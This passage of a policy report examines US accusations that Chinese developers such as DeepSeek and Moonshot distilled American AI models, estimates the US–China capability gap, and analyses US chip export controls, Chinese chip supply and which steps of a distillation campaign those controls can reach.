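| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September) |

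The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which don't match the name of any OpenAI model in the data. The agencies may have meant GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, both released on 14 April 2025.

At least eight of the twelve teachers were released after the original R1, so they can't have contributed to it or to the original V3. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, but neither was a reasoning model that wrote long chains of thought, so they are unlikely sources for R1's main ability. The $5.6 million figure is for the original V3, so any answers from the listed models that it leaves out must have come from the GPT-4 generation.

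The list makes more sense if the agencies meant the whole V3 and R1 families. DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7 for the March update to V3, and the Gemini previews for the new R1 in May. Claude Sonnet 4 came out only six days before the new R1, but three months before V3.1. The dating errors don't disprove the accusation that DeepSeek distilled US models, but they make the advisory weak evidence about which US models it used for which of its own.

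### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

A more recent accusation concerns Kimi K3, Moonshot's largest model. In July 2026, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model, on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The September advisory repeated the claim, saying Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 because it came out too late. Other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

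According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended access for all users on 12 June after the US government applied export controls to the model, and restored access on 1 July. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and US government AI testing bodies.

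A Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, joked that the company must have set a Guinness record by distilling Fable 5 and training a frontier model in 15 days. According to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, he counted from 1 July. Fable 5 was also available for three days in June, which makes about 18 days before K3's release. A company that collected answers in June would have had another five weeks to use them.

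Moonshot could have collected a useful set of answers from Fable 5 in three days in June. It averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day from May to July, so three days would have produced about 750,000 answers if it had sent every request to Fable 5. That is not far below the million or so prompts in a typical fine-tuning set.

The compute for fine-tuning would not have been an obstacle either. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 16 of its 896 experts, which implies at least 50 billion active parameters. If the true number is 100 billion, one pass over a million examples of DeepSeek's average length would take about 3,600 H800 GPU-hours at 25% utilisation. By the earlier estimate of 12 bytes per parameter, it would take at least 420 H800s to hold the model in memory for training. A cluster of 512 could finish the pass in about seven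 hours.

The later stages are much harder to fit in. *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on Hugging Face about K3's technical report, describes fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning of nine specialist models, which Moonshot then combined through on-policy distillation. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that the agentic part of the reinforcement learning used 51 million isolated environments. If Moonshot had added Fable 5's answers at the fine-tuning stage, it would have had to repeat much of this work within five weeks. Moonshot says that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising GPU code late in the model's development, so a capable K3 existed well before the release.

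Moonshot could have used Fable 5 in smaller ways, for example to grade answers or write tasks near the end of training. It may have sent some requests only to test the model, since it compared Fable 5 with K3 on many benchmarks. Some of the answers may not have come from Fable 5. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, Anthropic sends it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened on 35% of tasks in Moonshot's evaluation on SWE Marathon, a coding benchmark.

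The dates therefore fit Lambert's account better than the agencies'. Fable 5 may have contributed a little to the K3 model released on 16 July, but it is unlikely to have contributed much. Answers collected after that date could have gone into later updates.

Older Claude models are more plausible teachers. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes several from 2025, which would have left plenty of time for distillation. In January 2026, users noticed that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Lambert attributes this to training on Claude's text, because a model learns phrases that regularly appear together. The model's use of Claude's name is good evidence that Claude's text was in the training data, but it can't show how much of K2.5's ability came from that text.

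K3's weaknesses are also ambiguous evidence. In the joint evaluation, K3 did not take full control of the target program in any of 41 software-exploitation tasks, while the leading US models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. That is plausible, because providers block many cyber requests, which would make good examples hard for a distiller to collect. But K3 also trails in advanced mathematics, where providers have no such reason to refuse. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Moonshot may have put more effort into other skills.

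### The gap between US and Chinese models

If distillation saves Chinese developers a lot of compute, it should help them stay closer to the US frontier. Analysts usually measure the gap by how many months ago the best US model reached the level of the best Chinese one. Epoch AI put the average gap from 2023 to the end of 2025 at 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

K3's release started an argument over whether the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to K3's first place in a test of front-end coding, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot itself said that K3's overall performance still trailed both of those models. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, compared two indices. One, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives agentic tasks and short coding problems 58% of the weight. The other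 is Epoch AI's index, which estimates a model's general ability C from all its available scores. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s × (C − D)))

D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A high score on an easy test therefore adds little to the estimate, whereas a fixed average would count it in full.

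| Measure | Chinese model | Months behind the US frontier |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, nine benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 | about 8 |
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest US models | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, long-term trend | Kimi K3 | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI index, nearest US models | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch AI index, long-term trend | Kimi K3 | 6.1 |

CAISI's benchmarks included two that developers could not have trained on, which makes its estimate harder to inflate. Scaling01 calculated K3's score on the Epoch AI index from early results, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. In October 2026, SCSP cited scores of 158 for K3 and 163 for Fable 5. Scaling01 found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores rose by 14 to 18 points a year, which would put K3 about five months behind. The best recent estimate of the gap in general ability is therefore around five months as of K3's release,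 with much smaller gaps in some kinds of coding. This estimate doesn't reflect the delays that Chinese developers reported in late 2026.

The estimate also covers only models that companies have released or tested publicly. Scaling01 expected that Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic gave it to selected organisations in April 2026.

Changes in the gap don't closely match the reported campaigns. By SCSP's approximate figures from Epoch AI's index, the gap shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 it had grown to about 9 points, even though the agencies describe campaigns by several companies that year. It then fell to 5 with K3. Distillation may have kept the gap from growing further in 2025, or it may have had little effect. The scores are compatible with both, and SCSP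 warns that convergence doesn't establish what caused it.

Many other things can change the gap. US companies may release a strong model early or hold it back, and Chinese companies may get more chips or use them better. For example, Moonshot attributes a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over Kimi K2 to K3's new design, training methods and data. Moonshot doesn't separate these causes, so some of the gain could come from distilled data.

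Followers can also learn from a leader without copying its outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Academic researchers came fairly close to its performance within seven months, with only a rough outline of how it worked and perhaps half the training compute. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, once they knew the approach worked.

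Comparing training compute doesn't isolate the effect of distillation either. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about eight times the 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking, yet the Kimi model scored about 3 points higher on Epoch's index. Moonshot released its model more than eight months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, and could use what the field had learned in the meantime.

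A developer could measure the effect directly by training the same base model twice, with and without a closed model's answers, and then giving both versions the same reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's Qwen experiment was only a partial test, because the distilled version had no reinforcement learning.

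## The chip rules and the computing power Chinese developers can reach

US export rules determine which advanced chips a Chinese developer can legally buy and, since November 2026, how much computing power it can rent abroad without a licence. The rules limit how fast a chip or a data centre can compute, but not how many operations a company performs over time.

### How the rules measure a chip

US export regulations rate each chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

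TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because each step counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. If a chip can handle several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

Many chips work twice as fast on numbers half as long, but multiplying speed by bit length cancels out that difference in TPP. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way. TPP doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, so two chips with the same rating can differ greatly in how well they train a large model.

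The last column of the table uses the limit for rented computing in the November 2026 rule, which is 12,000,000 TPP.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | Chips needed for 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,370 | 5,070 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,990 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100, H800 or H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 570 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 330 |

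### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The controls began on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes these rules, said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that the controls would restrict China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips with military uses.

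The first version of the chip rules covered only chips that combined high computing speed with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's computing speed but had slower links. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap a year later. The rule dropped the link-speed test and covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, slightly below the A100's rating. It also covered some slower chips with high performance for their area. BIS extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries beyond China to make it harder to buy chips through them. It would normally approve licences for those countries, but not if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

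Commenters on the 2022 version of the rules made some of the same arguments that people make about the current ones. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American products the rule blocked. Other commenters asked for more notice before such rules took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese companies time to buy chipmaking equipment and stockpile components.

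Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. Its TPP is about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold for a second tier of controls on chips of its kind. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's computing speed but more memory bandwidth, so it is much better suited to serving models than to training them. The US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, but said that summer it would grant them.

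In December 2024, BIS also restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need to supply their processors with data. The restriction directly affects Chinese chip designers because few companies make this memory.

The Biden administration's last major change, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the following year and a half as a period of uncertainty, because the rule also contained provisions that confirmed earlier guidance. BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026.

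### The H200 licences of 2026

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the rules for direct chip sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, though the MI325X is very close to the TPP limit. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits.

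The H200 performs as many operations per second as the H100 and has more and faster memory. An unrestricted supply would therefore have let Chinese developers buy a better training chip than the H800s DeepSeek used. But the rule came with several conditions:

- A seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States.
- The exports must not delay American orders or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
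- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

The licence application must also list any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

The easier review applied only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applied if a Chinese company wanted the same H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, or if a seller wanted to send chips on to China from a third country.

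Few H200 chips reached China. On 24 February 2026, a Commerce Department official, David Peters, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By mid-May the department had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy them, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, but Nvidia still hadn't shipped any. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) attributes the delay to the US conditions and to security concerns in Beijing. The number of licences is therefore a poor measure of supply, since either government can block sales. Nvidia halted shipments in November 2026.

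### The rule on rented computing

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a BIS opinion of January 2009, which held that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export. BIS confirmed that position in 2014. Renting didn't move the chips, so the controls on shipping them didn't apply to the customer. Under the same reasoning, a company could let foreigners use software on a US server, provided they couldn't download it.

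The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a new rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) quotes the rule as requiring data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks on direct and indirect ownership.

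#### What needs a licence

The rule still controls the movement of chips rather than the sale of computing time. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

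Significant means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Dividing by the H100's rating gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Dividing by the bit length gives their combined peak speed on 16-bit numbers:

12,000,000 trillion ÷ 16 = 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 total about 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the 2026 limit. That limit is also lower than one in the AI Diffusion Rule. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exception in that rule for deliveries of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to one recipient, or about 1,700 H100s, which it presents as posing no significant security risk. But the exception counted new deliveries each year, while the 2026 limit applies to the computing power a data centre provides.

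Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a single system. So an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading one large cluster over several connected buildings. Data centres without such links would presumably each have their own limit.

The two law firms' summaries leave some doubt about whether the limit applies to each customer based in the listed countries or to all of them together. Morrison Foerster writes of computing power provided to "companies" based in those countries, and advises operators to consider separating the chips that serve them from the rest. Wiley's summary refers to "an entity". Ten Chinese companies that each rent 100 H100s in one data centre would exceed a combined limit, but each would be far below a limit applied per customer.

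The rule also applies after the original sale. If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later uses them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies, the change of use can require a licence. The usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of US content doesn't apply, so a controlled chip is still covered when it is built into a foreign-made server. The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose what products or videos to show people.

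#### Existing data centres and the five added countries

Data centres that already provided more than the limit must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date. According to Morrison Foerster, those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions" under the rule. That could be a serious threat to an operator that needs a steady supply of new Nvidia chips, but it matters less to one that has all the chips it wants.

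The law firm also thinks some of the rule's statements about whether earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged. BIS appears to claim that some past rentals to Chinese companies already broke the rules, even though its opinions had treated remote computing as outside them.

Separately, sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Johnson, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent can qualify for an exclusion if the seller reports the transaction. The licence requirement has no 12,000,000 TPP minimum, so it can cover smaller deliveries that the data-centre provision would miss.

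The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre products unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has limited the ways they can do so.

As an interim final rule, it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to use them to address the threshold and the method of adding sites together, either of which BIS could change. The published rule allows Chinese AI companies to use advanced chips in other countries below the limit, although The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had described the planned rule as preventing such use. How much training a company can do below the limit depends on how long it can keep the chips running.

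### Domestic chips

Huawei is the main Chinese supplier of AI chips. Its Ascend 910C joins two processors in one package and performs about 800 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, about 80% of an H100's speed. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. For 2025, the two accounts imply 200,000 to 300,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to 160,000 to 240,000 H100s.

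A shortage of high-bandwidth memory may keep Huawei from reaching its 2026 target. Each 910C needs eight stacks of it. Huawei stockpiled foreign memory before the December 2024 restrictions, but once that runs out, it will depend on Chinese production. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Huawei's 2026 output would then have the computing power of 200,000 to 240,000 H100s, compared with 480,000 if it met its plan. These are forecasts from 2025, and remaining stocks or Huawei's own new memory could raise the memory-limited estimate.

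Other Chinese companies add to the supply. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon planned to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but that only about a fifth of the processors it received from its foundry worked. A low yield makes each working chip more expensive and takes up factory capacity that Huawei also needs.

#### The Horinger site

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November, gives more recent evidence of what Huawei has installed. It estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to 81,000 H100s, based on satellite images of the cooling equipment, company disclosures, and data on which chips were available and how much power they use.

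| Date | Development | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | First building operating | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Second building operating | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Third building operating | 81,000 |
| December 2026 | Fourth building operating (projected) | 104,000 |
| February 2028 | Fifth building operating (projected) | 141,000 |

At its August size, the site has as much peak computing power as 40 clusters like the one DeepSeek used for V3, and more than 100 times the limit for rented computing. Huawei, not a model developer, owns the chips and may divide their capacity among many customers. US controls on chip sales and rental can't remove this capacity, but controls on memory and chipmaking equipment can slow the site's expansion.

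The site's chips use more electricity than Nvidia's H100 for the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the site's computers draw 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws at most about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The projections for the last building also imply that the newer Ascend 950DT will have less raw speed than the 910C. Epoch AI assumes that the building has room for 100,000 of these chips and that 76% will be installed. Those 76,000 chips would add 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about half an H100 each. If Huawei switches from the 910C to the 950DT, it would therefore have to make more chips to keep its total computing power from falling.

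#### Training on domestic chips

Domestic chips are harder to use for training than for serving. If one chip fails while serving users, the operator can send its requests to other chips. A large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange results many times a minute, and a single failure can stop them all. Slower links between chips make every chip wait longer. Because each domestic chip is also slower, the run needs more chips and therefore more links.

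Software is another obstacle. Most developers have written their training programs for Nvidia's CUDA, a set of tools that has been in development far longer than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. To switch to Huawei's chips, they have to rewrite and tune the parts that determine speed, and find new errors. The 910C also lacks the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that DeepSeek used to speed up V3's pretraining.

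The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next reasoning model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but couldn't complete a successful run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend chips for inference.

Huawei has nevertheless trained large models on its own hardware. In April 2025, its researchers described Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. By the 6 × N × D rule, this took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as pretraining the student in the worked example. A month later, they described a model much like DeepSeek-V3, with 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion were active. They reported 30% utilisation on about 6,000 chips, within the 15 to 35% range that Denain and Wu assume for H800s.

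Chinese developers can therefore pretrain a large model without Nvidia chips. But Huawei's researchers had the unusual advantage of access to the chips' designers, and their utilisation figures come from a system that had already been extensively tuned. Another company would have to put in engineering time and go through failed runs to reach that point. This is a bigger problem for research than for a single final training run, because each new idea may need new code.

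### Imported chips, legal and smuggled

Chinese companies have probably got more chips from legal imports than from Huawei, although the imported chips are slower. In 2024, analysts expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s in China that year. A million H20s equal only about 150,000 H100s by TPP, but this understates their value for serving, where memory speed often matters more. Chinese companies also kept the A100s, H800s and other chips they bought before each was banned, as the rules allow.

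Smuggling is much harder to measure, because buyers and sellers hide it. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Prosecutors have documented far fewer chips, but court cases cover only the schemes that investigators uncovered, so their count is a minimum. In December 2025, for example, the US Justice Department described a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 5,000 chips at $32,000 each.

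The most important allegation is that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Reuters reported this in February 2026, before the model's release, citing a senior US official who said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official didn't explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

Blackwell chips exceed the limits of the January 2026 rule, so no licence under it could account for the ones DeepSeek reportedly used. If the chips were in Inner Mongolia, someone must have brought them into China in breach of the controls. If DeepSeek used them in another country, the training might have been legal at the time. Whether the case shows a failure of enforcement or a gap in the rules therefore depends on where the chips were, and the only public evidence of their location is one anonymous official's statement.

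Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't establish how many chips DeepSeek had. Matching the peak speed of the cluster used for V3 would take about 900 B200s, which fit in little more than a hundred servers. Smugglers could supply that many far more easily than the hundreds of thousands of chips that the largest US developers use.

### Rented chips in South-East Asia

Chinese companies have rented chips in several of the countries that the November rule singles out. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training models in South-East Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives of training data and used about 300 rented Nvidia servers there. If each server held eight H100-class chips, that would be 2,400 chips,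 about three times the new limit.

The same newspaper reported in November 2025 that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a data centre whose customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company. At the B200's rating, these chips come to 83 million TPP, about seven times the limit. Both arrangements would now need a licence if they were still running. The limit therefore covers rentals of clusters comparable to DeepSeek's, if the data centre's operator knows who the customer is.

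The largest reported case involves the data-centre company Megaspeed. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and writes that some of the chips may have gone to China. The Information estimated that more than $7 billion of Nvidia chips were sold to China through the people behind those deals. US policymakers are examining the company. Nvidia said in 2025 that its own checks had found no sign of diversion.

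If each chip cost $30,000 to $50,000, including its share of the server, $12 billion would buy 240,000 to 400,000 chips, and $7 billion would buy 140,000 to 230,000. Either figure would make this one company as important a source as Huawei's entire production in 2025. But deals may include chips that Nvidia hasn't delivered, and Megaspeed could have rented part of its capacity to customers outside China. Any chips it passed on to China would belong with the smuggled ones, so adding the full amount to both channels would count them twice.

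Rental depends more on US decisions than domestic production does. A Chinese developer that loses access to a rented data centre in Malaysia is left with no chips, while one that bought H800s in 2023 still owns them. Renters can move to smaller data centres, conceal their ownership or find operators that ignore the rule, but large clusters of the newest chips are hard to hide and need regular service from the supplier.

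### The total supply and the US lead

The table brings the estimates together. It converts chips by TPP, which suits training better than serving.

| Channel | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910C production | 2025 | 200,000–300,000 | 160,000–240,000 |
| Huawei 910C production (forecast) | 2026 | 250,000–600,000 | 200,000–480,000 |
| Legal H20 sales | 2024 | About 1 million | About 150,000 |
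| Licensed H200 sales | January to mid-May 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| Smuggled chips | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | About 140,000 if all matched the H100 |
| Megaspeed's reported deals, all customers | Up to November 2026 | 240,000–400,000 | 240,000 or more if all matched the H100 |

Without Megaspeed, the middle estimate for smuggling and the ranges for the other channels add up to between 650,000 and 1 million H100-equivalents. The true stock is probably larger, because this total leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, smuggling since 2024, H20 sales in 2025 and everything companies bought earlier. Many companies share these chips, and a large share of them serve users or run systems other than language models, such as video recommendation.

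One US developer, OpenAI, has a comparable amount. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, put its computing capacity at about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. That would power almost 1.4 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, which includes some cooling and other equipment. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so OpenAI's capacity was probably equivalent to more H100s than that. Like the Chinese total, this figure includes the chips that serve users.

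Individual sites also differ in size. In July 2025, Elon Musk said xAI was training its Grok models on 230,000 chips in one cluster, including 30,000 from the Blackwell generation. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s and each of the others as one, the cluster equalled about 275,000 H100s. A year later, Huawei's Horinger site had reached less than a third of that capacity.

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in their data and China about 15%. These shares are rough, because the data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total and Chinese owners have reasons to conceal their systems. The researchers also counted machines by location, so chips that Alibaba rents in Malaysia don't appear in China's share.

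The gap between individual developers can be wider than the gap between the countries. Anthropic, for example, spends more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai. Alibaba and ByteDance are probably closer to the US leaders, because they have far more money than those two companies and have their own cloud businesses. They are also the kind of customer most exposed to the November 2026 rule, because they had been renting advanced chips abroad for training.

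## Which steps of a campaign chip controls can reach

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote of distillation that "executing this extraction at scale requires access to advanced chips," and concluded that restricting chips limits unauthorised distillation as well as direct training. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, repeated the point a month later in *AI Distillation Attacks*, citing Anthropic. Neither estimated how much compute distillation requires.

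The claim that distillation requires advanced chips can mean that a company needs them to collect another model's answers, or that it needs them to turn those answers into a better model. If collecting answers requires advanced chips, export controls can keep a campaign from starting. If only the later work requires them, a company can collect as many answers as it can pay for, and the controls affect only what it builds with those answers.

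### Collecting the answers

Anthropic's description of the campaigns suggests that collecting the data takes little hardware, since proxy services passed the companies' requests to Claude, which ran on its providers' chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that distillation spares Chinese developers' own limited compute because US infrastructure generates the data.

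Even the largest known campaign, Alibaba's, needed only an ordinary internet connection. On its busiest day, Alibaba sent about 35 requests a second. If each request had carried 154,000 tokens, the average for a coding step, the traffic would have been about 22 megabytes a second.

A distiller might also use its own model to write the prompts. The worked example needs 20 million prompts if each reply is 5,000 tokens long. Writing 500 tokens per prompt with a model that has 37 billion active parameters would take about 4,200 H800 GPU-hours at 5% utilisation, a sixth of the GPU-hours needed for one fine-tuning pass.

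A company needs its own chips if it runs an open-weight teacher itself. CNAS expects this kind of copying to follow a successful campaign, because other Chinese developers can then learn from the model the first developer publishes. But generating 100 billion tokens with a teacher of DeepSeek-V3's size would occupy 760 H100s for at most two and a half days.

Export law does little to restrict the querying either. CNAS noted in June 2026 that BIS does not treat answers from an API as a controlled item. The November rule's licence requirement applies to companies that move chips while knowing how a data centre will use them, and customers with false accounts hide that use. The requirement has this scope even though the rule refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power, which might seem to include an API.

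Chip shortages are also unlikely to limit collection indirectly, by making companies gather only as many answers as they can train on. Alibaba averaged 1.6 million exchanges a day, or about 16 billion tokens at 10,000 per exchange. Fine-tuning the worked example's student once on all of them, as fast as they arrived, would take about 170 H100s at 25% utilisation. Under the November rule's computing limit, one foreign data centre can rent a Chinese company more than four times that many without needing a licence.

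### Using the answers

Anthropic's claim is much stronger for the steps that come after collecting the answers. CNAS argues that controls limit the compute available for using the answers to build better models and for deploying those models at scale. IAPS likewise wrote in a follow-up memo that advanced chips help distillers use the answers they collect. But the steps vary so much in the compute they need that the controls barely affect some of them.

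The table breaks the worked example into steps. No company or agency has published such a breakdown, so the figures are calculated from the rules of thumb, DeepSeek's records and other developers' research spending. The fourth column shows how long each step would take on 12,000,000 TPP of rented chips, about 760 H100s. A control "binds" if it would noticeably slow or shrink the step for a developer that already owns a few hundred older Nvidia chips.

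| Step | FLOP | Whose chips | Time at the rental limit | Do import limits bind? | Does the remote-access rule bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying | 2 × 10²² to 2 × 10²³ | Provider's | – | No | No |
| Filtering and checking | 7.4 × 10²¹ | Developer's or provider's | 11 hours | Hardly | No |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 2.2 × 10²² | Developer's | 33 hours | Hardly | No |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.7 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²³ | Developer's | 15 days | Partly | Hardly |
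| Experiments | Up to 9 × 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Developer's | 1.5 to 4.2 years | Yes | Partly |
| Pretraining | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Developer's, unless it downloads a base model | 203 days | Yes | Yes |
| Serving a million users for a year | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Developer's | Needs 190 to 940 H100s all year | Partly | Yes, for popular services |

The filtering estimate assumes that an open model of the student's size reads every answer once. A developer can skip filtering, which Guha and colleagues found made little difference, or pay to use a closed model for it. CNAS lists data cleaning and grading among the tasks for which distillers use US models.

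The figure for experiments comes from the spending ratios that Denain and Wu estimated for Epoch AI. At those ratios, the research behind a model like the student in the worked example would take 10 to 28 million GPU-hours. The number of operations is an upper estimate because it assumes that chips run at 25% efficiency, and small test runs are often less efficient.

Experiments take the most compute, but the remote-access rule may affect them less than it affects pretraining, because it counts data centres together only if they are linked. A hundred small experiments can run in several unconnected data centres, while one large pretraining run needs all its chips to exchange results constantly. Operators of a popular service also tend to balance requests between sites, which Morrison Foerster lists as a feature of linked data centres, so the rule may count those sites together.

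The serving estimate assumes that each user sends ten requests a day, each 5,400 tokens long including the reply, which is the average on OpenRouter. The lower number of chips assumes 25% utilisation, and the higher number assumes 5%. Under the same assumptions, renting up to the limit would support between 0.8 million and 4 million users.

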